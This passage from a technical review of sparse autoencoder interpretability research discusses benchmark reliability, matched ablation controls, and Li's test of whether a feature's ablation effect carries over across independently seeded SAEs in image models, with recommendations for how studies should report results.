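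Shuffling the decoder reduced both the Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation scores to about zero, but the scores failed more basic checks. With 500 features removed, both declined as SAEs trained for longer, as if training made the SAEs worse. On synthetic data with known features, Spurious Correlation Removal in its standard setting ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. Targeted Probe Perturbation had almost no correlation with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones.

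The better measures also often miss small differences between SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only seven of the 34 scores reliably told the variants apart, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different variant scored best for each seed. In the synthetic tests, sparse probing scores tended to rise with the quality of the directions. But in sparse probing's standard setting, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, even though average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin couldn't check label scores or RAVEL this way, because both need a real language model or real text.

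The audit makes the near-ties weaker evidence that SAEs learn nothing useful. But it supports Korznikov and colleagues' narrower conclusion that good benchmark scores don't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. They describe their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods rather than of SAEs themselves, and Heap and colleagues add a similar caveat.

### What the near-ties imply for a single feature

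If a feature has passed a matched control, changing that particular direction has a larger effect than changing comparable ones. This remains true however well a random SAE scores on RAVEL, because the benchmarks average over many features or edit groups of them.

The near-ties do limit what we can infer when a feature passes a matched control. In the earlier example of a component that responds only to a direction w, pushing along a soft-frozen feature with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to w would have about 30 times the effect of a typical random direction in 2,304 dimensions. Other features from the same SAE would also have little effect unless they had learned something similar. The feature would therefore pass easily, although 64% of its squared length is left over from its random start. Passing is evidence that a feature's direction overlaps with one the network uses, but not that the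 two are the same.

A more direct test would apply the matched controls to soft-frozen SAEs, which the benchmark comparisons above did not do. In the Pythia experiments, ablation supported the labels of 45% of the features tested. If ablation supported a similar share for a soft-frozen SAE on the same layers, partial overlap with the network's directions would be enough to explain the 45%. A much lower share would be evidence that the trained SAE's more precise directions matter.

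## Whether a feature's effect carries over to another seed

A feature's counterpart in a new training run can have a different index but the same effect. Suppose removing feature 1,817 from one SAE changes a network's output in a particular way. Removing its match in another seed's SAE, feature 66, may change the output in the same way. If it does, the original finding still holds under the new index. Matching features by direction only suggests which ones to compare. To find out whether their effects agree, researchers have to remove each feature separately and compare the results.

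In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li of Columbia University tests whether a feature's effect carries over to another seed in two image models. Meta trained DINOv2 on images alone, and Google trained SigLIP on images paired with text. Both models divide a picture into patches and pass one vector per patch through twelve layers. DINOv2 also has a vector for the whole picture.

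### The output test

Li trained five SAEs on the same layer, each from its own seed, and sampled 128 features from each. One-to-one matching on the decoder directions gave every sampled feature a partner in each of the other four SAEs, for a total of 640 × 4 = 2,560 pairs. The output test has three steps:

1. Subtract the first feature's contribution from every vector at the chosen layer, run the later layers, and record the change in every output vector. Call this change δ.
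2. Start again from the original activations and do the same with the partner, using the strengths that the second SAE assigns to it. Call this change δ′.
3. Compute the output error, Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖², summing over all the output vectors for 500 images that played no part in training the SAEs.

A pair passes if its output error is at most 0.25, so the difference between the two effects can be at most half as long as the first effect. For example, if δ is (4, 0) and δ′ is (4, 2), the error is 4/16 = 0.25, and the pair just passes. It would also just pass if δ′ were (2, 0), which is half of δ. If the partner has no effect, the error is 1.

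The test isn't symmetric, because it divides by the size of the first effect only. If the partner's effect is twice as large as the first feature's, the error is 1 and the pair fails. Starting from the partner gives an error of 0.25, and the pair passes.

### How many pairs pass

Li ran the test in three settings. In the table, a "strong match" is a pair of features whose decoder directions and encoder rows both have a cosine similarity above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose use a similar rule to count shared features.

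| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Average active features per vector | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Strong matches, of 2,560 | 512 (20%) | 1,338 (52%) | 2,016 (79%) |
| Strong matches that fail | 208 | 281 | 226 |
| Features that pass in all four other SAEs, of 640 | 50 (8%) | 211 (33%) | 368 (58%) |

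Only strong matches passed, and not all of them did. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 strong matches (41%) failed, so a researcher who relied on the usual similarity rule there would have wrongly expected the effects of those features to carry over to the other seed.

Whether a pair passes depends largely on the feature. At layer 6, 50 of the 640 features passed with all four partners. If each pair had an independent 12% chance of passing, a feature would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of passing with all four, and we would expect none of the 640 to do so.

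The settings differ in several ways, so the table can't show why the pass rates are so different. One comparison changes only the dictionary size. Li had developed the test on layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 features, where 41% of the pairs passed. With 3,072 features, 70% passed. This fits the earlier finding that larger dictionaries usually share a smaller fraction of their features.

The low rate at layer 6 may have more to do with sparsity than with depth. A code with 552 active features for a vector of 768 numbers is hardly sparse. The uniqueness theorem discussed earlier requires at least twice as many dimensions as active features, so it can't apply there. The SAEs were also trained on only 4,000 images, or about a million vectors for DINOv2, and training used each vector about 80 times. Ghosh and colleagues found that features in language-model SAEs became more reproducible with more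 data, so training on more images might raise the pass rates.

### Controls and later additions

Li used three controls:

- SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random. None of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed.
- SAEs trained on Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the real activations. One pair out of 2,560 passed for DINOv2 layer 11 and none for SigLIP. Li trained no such SAEs for DINOv2 layer 6.
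- The trained SAEs with the partners shuffled, so that each feature got the partner of another. None of 4,608 pairs passed.

The first control shows that the test isn't lenient, but it is an easy control to pass. Among 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest one to a given feature typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.14, so removing it is very unlikely to have the same effect. The Gaussian control is more informative because its SAEs learned from data with the same overall spread as the real activations, and effects still didn't carry over. A harder control would pair each feature with the second-closest direction in the other trained SAE. If those pairs often passed too, the test would not be identifying a unique counterpart.

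Li fixed the limit of 0.25 and the first two controls before measuring the three settings, and added the shuffled partners and the results under other limits afterwards. The pass rates were 7.5%, 34% and 61% with a limit of 0.1, and 16%, 46% and 75% with a limit of 0.5, so the choice of limit changes the percentages but not the order of the settings. On 500 new images, the number of passing pairs hardly changed in any setting.

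Li planned to test whether features whose effect carries over to another seed also keep their meaning. This required naming each feature after the type of object its activity covers in the picture, but in every setting more than nine in ten features got no name, which left too few to make the comparison.

### Why a similar direction is not enough

Comparing what two features add at the layer takes much less compute than running the later layers. Li calls this measure the layer error and added it after seeing the main results. It uses the same formula as the output error, with the features' contributions at the layer in place of their effects on the output.

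Suppose the first feature adds z d to a vector and its partner adds z′ d′, where z and z′ are their strengths and d and d′ are directions of length 1. If c is the cosine similarity of the directions, the squared difference between the contributions is

z² + z′² − 2c z z′

Summing this over all the vectors and dividing by the sum of z² gives

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here r is the strength ratio, the norm of the partner's list of strengths divided by the norm of the first feature's list. The code cosine ρ is the cosine similarity between those two lists. It is 1 if the features are active on the same inputs in the same proportions, and 0 if they are never active together.

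With c = 0.95, ρ = 0.9 and r = 1, the layer error is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.29. This exceeds 0.25, so the pair fails at the layer even though both similarities look high. With c = 0.98, ρ = 0.95 and the same r, the error is about 0.14 and the pair passes.

Two features can meet the 0.25 error limit only if their direction cosine c is at least about 0.87. For given values of c and ρ, the error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². This is at most 0.25 only if cρ is at least √0.75, or about 0.87, and since ρ can't exceed 1, c must be at least that large too. With a direction cosine of 0.7, the layer error is at least 0.51, even if the two features are active on exactly the same inputs.

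Meeting the common threshold of 0.7 therefore never guarantees that two features make similar contributions, and under this limit a pair at exactly 0.7 cannot. Even feature 1,817 and its match, at 0.97, would need a code cosine of at least 0.89 to make similar contributions.

The gap can be large, as in the earlier example of a property stored as a circle. When the two sets of axes are 45 degrees apart, matched features have a direction cosine of 0.707 and a code cosine of about 0.76, but the layer error is 0.93, almost as high as when nothing is removed.

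Mismatched activations are as damaging as mismatched directions. To check the test, Li copied each SAE, kept every decoder direction, and moved the encoder rows to different features. All 640 pairs had a direction cosine of 1, but none passed the output test.

### Whether the later layers agree

The layer error predicts the output test well. Predicting a pass whenever the layer error is at most 0.25 was wrong for 34, 23 and 34 of the 2,560 pairs in the three settings. Li compared this with a weights-only rule, fixed in advance, that requires a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71. That rule was wrong for 57, 66 and 86 pairs, mostly because it rejected pairs that pass. The layer error remained the better predictor on new images and on a second sample of features.

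Two matched features from different seeds can make similar contributions at their own layer and still affect the output differently, because later layers don't treat all differences equally. Suppose the first feature contributes (1, 0) and its partner contributes (1, 0.4). The squared error at that layer is 0.4² = 0.16, which is low enough to pass. If later layers double the second number and leave the first alone, the effects on the output are (1, 0) and (1, 0.8), and the squared output error is 0.64. If they ignore the second number, the output error is 0.

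Li found one pair that behaved like the first case on three separate sets of images. On the last set, its layer error was 0.178 and its output error was 0.451. Wrongly accepting a pair like this is worse than losing a usable match by wrongly rejecting one, because it leads a researcher to conclude that an edit works in another SAE when it does not.

For DINOv2 layer 6, computing the layer error took about 0.01 seconds per pair and running the output test took about 1.1 seconds, not counting the passes they share. Li therefore suggests screening pairs with the layer error and running the output test where the final effect matters.

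### When several features might replace one

A feature's effect may fail to carry over because the second SAE splits the feature into several. To test this, Li replaced the single matching feature with a group. One method added features from the second SAE one at a time, up to a maximum of eight, to approximate the original feature's contribution. The other used a weighted sum of all the features in the second SAE.

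Neither helped much. The weighted sum passed for 345, 1,104 and 1,852 pairs, compared with 304, 1,057 and 1,790 for the single partners. Among the pairs that were not strong matches, it passed for only 2 of 2,048, 4 of 1,222 and 11 of 544. Simple splitting therefore explains few of the failures, at least in these SAEs.

Rotated axes could still be the explanation, because a weighted sum can't undo the rotation. In the circle example, the feature at 0 degrees adds only a horizontal amount. The features at 45 and 315 degrees add up to a horizontal vector only when they are equally active, and their activity changes from point to point. The best fixed weights leave a layer error of about 0.43. Two SAEs can therefore capture the same plane perfectly even when there is no way to remove the same feature from both.

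### Whether the features that recur matter more

Gerasimov and colleagues compared the importance of stable features, which reappear in nearly every run, with that of unstable ones, which reappear in almost none. They removed either N stable features or 4N unstable ones from the GPT-2 SAE's reconstruction and patched the result into the network. For each N, they drew ten random sets of each kind.

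They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones because unstable features are active less than half as often on average. The removed unstable features accounted for about 1.6 times as many activations as the stable ones, but removing them barely changed the explained variance and raised the next-token loss only modestly. Removing the stable features made both measures substantially worse.

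The lower frequency of unstable features can't explain this gap. Differences in strength might explain part of it, since more of the stable features have a very high average strength when active, so removing them can be a larger edit. The experiment matched the groups only approximately, by how often the features are active.

The result also doesn't show that any particular unstable feature is unimportant. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 100,000, and removing it raises the loss on that token by 2, which cuts the probability of the correct next token to about a seventh of its original value. The average loss over all tokens rises by only 0.00002. Removing another feature, active on 1% of tokens, might raise the loss on each of those tokens by a negligible 0.01 but raise the average by 0.0001, five times as much.

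Averaging over web text could hide the effect of a rare feature, such as the orphan feature for country names in Supreme Court citations. Web text contains few such citations, so removing the feature would barely change the average loss. A fairer test would measure the change in loss on the tokens where the feature is active and compare it with the effect of matched controls on the same tokens. Averaging over a group of features also hides differences between them, since one important feature among a hundred unimportant ones barely changes the average.

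Li found a similar but less consistent pattern in the image models. For each SAE, Li compared the features that passed in all four other SAEs with 200 random sets of the same size. The features that passed reconstructed more of the variation than every random set in all five SAEs for DINOv2 layer 6, in four of the five for SigLIP, and in only one of the five for DINOv2 layer 11.

The masking experiment doesn't test whether a stable feature's counterparts in other seeds have the same effect. Some may have noticeably different effects, because the matching threshold of 0.7 admits pairs that can't have the same effect at the layer.

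### The missing test in language models

No one appears to have published a test of Li's design in a language model, which would mean removing matched features from independently seeded SAEs, comparing the full changes in the output, and repeating the comparison with controls. The closest candidate is a benchmark of feature matching across seeds that was under review at Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2026. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, it compares matching methods such as cosine similarity and optimal transport, and judges the matches by their ablation effects and by substituting one feature for another. Whether it amounts to a test of Li's design depends on the models, the measure of agreement and the controls it uses.

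In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) also match features in a language model, but across layers rather than seeds. According to Li, they check each match by replacing one feature with the other. A successful replacement shows that two layers represent something similarly, but it doesn't show that another training run would find either feature.

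Measuring the behaviour of a whole SAE can't replace this test. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on 25 million and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. The two smaller runs reconstructed activations almost as well as the largest. With BatchTopK, though, only 17% of the features in the 25-million-token SAE and 29% in the 50-million-token SAE counted as shared with the 500-million-token SAE. Scores on RAVEL, the fact-editing benchmark, didn't rise steadily with more data. These comparisons vary the amount of data rather than the seed, but they show that two SAEs can perform similarly as a whole while most of their features differ.

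*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, with limited compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between decoder directions from different seeds was still within 1.5% of what random dictionaries would give. The study also includes a causal control, so it treats similarity between directions as needing further evidence.

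Existing measurements roughly indicate what a language-model test might find. Nelson and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.81 between matched directions in two TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M. A pair at that average would have a layer error of at least 0.34 and fail at the layer. Song and colleagues found an average of 0.96 for the most frequently active pairs. A pair at that average could pass if its code cosine were at least 0.90. Common features might therefore carry over much more often than rare ones. Checking this at the layer would take little compute, because it only requires running the same text through the model and both SAEs.

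### What a study should report

To check a causal claim in another SAE, a researcher has to find the feature there. The study making the claim should therefore identify the SAE it used and publish the feature's direction and other weights. For a TopK SAE, it should publish the weights of every feature, because the other features help determine when this one is active.

The study should also report the feature's strength on each token of a set of inputs, including weak activations and inputs where the feature is inactive, so that others can compute the code cosine and the strength ratio for any candidate match. A list of the ten strongest passages is not enough to compare activity, though it is enough to suggest a label.

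The report of the effect should give the exact edit, the token positions, how the SAE's error term was handled, and the result for each control. A later experiment can then repeat the edit on the matching feature in the second SAE and test whether that feature also beats its own controls. If it has a similar average effect but does not beat its controls, the result would not confirm the claim.

Finally, researchers should repeat the experiment over several independent seeds and include the seeds where they find no good match. They should choose each partner by its direction and activity before measuring its effect, to avoid the selection problem described earlier. Li recommends reporting how many pairs pass the output test alongside how many have a high direction cosine. Ghosh and colleagues recommend explicit reproducibility checks in any study of individual features.

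In a hypothetical example, removing the first SAE's legal-text feature, described earlier, lowers the logit for "court" by 0.60.

| Seed | Direction cosine | Code cosine | Strength ratio | Layer error | Change in "court" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.14 | −0.57 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.05 | 0.21 | −0.62 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.29 | −0.55 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.24 | −0.04 |

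If the partners in seeds 2, 3 and 4 also beat their controls, the effect on "court" carries over to three of the four new seeds. But seed 4 fails the comparison at the layer, so its partner may change other parts of the output differently. That would matter to someone who claims that the two features are the same unit, though not to someone who only wants to lower the score for "court". The output test could settle whether seed 4's partner is the same unit or only shares the effect on "court". For seed 5, the next step would be to look for a group of features that together have the effect.
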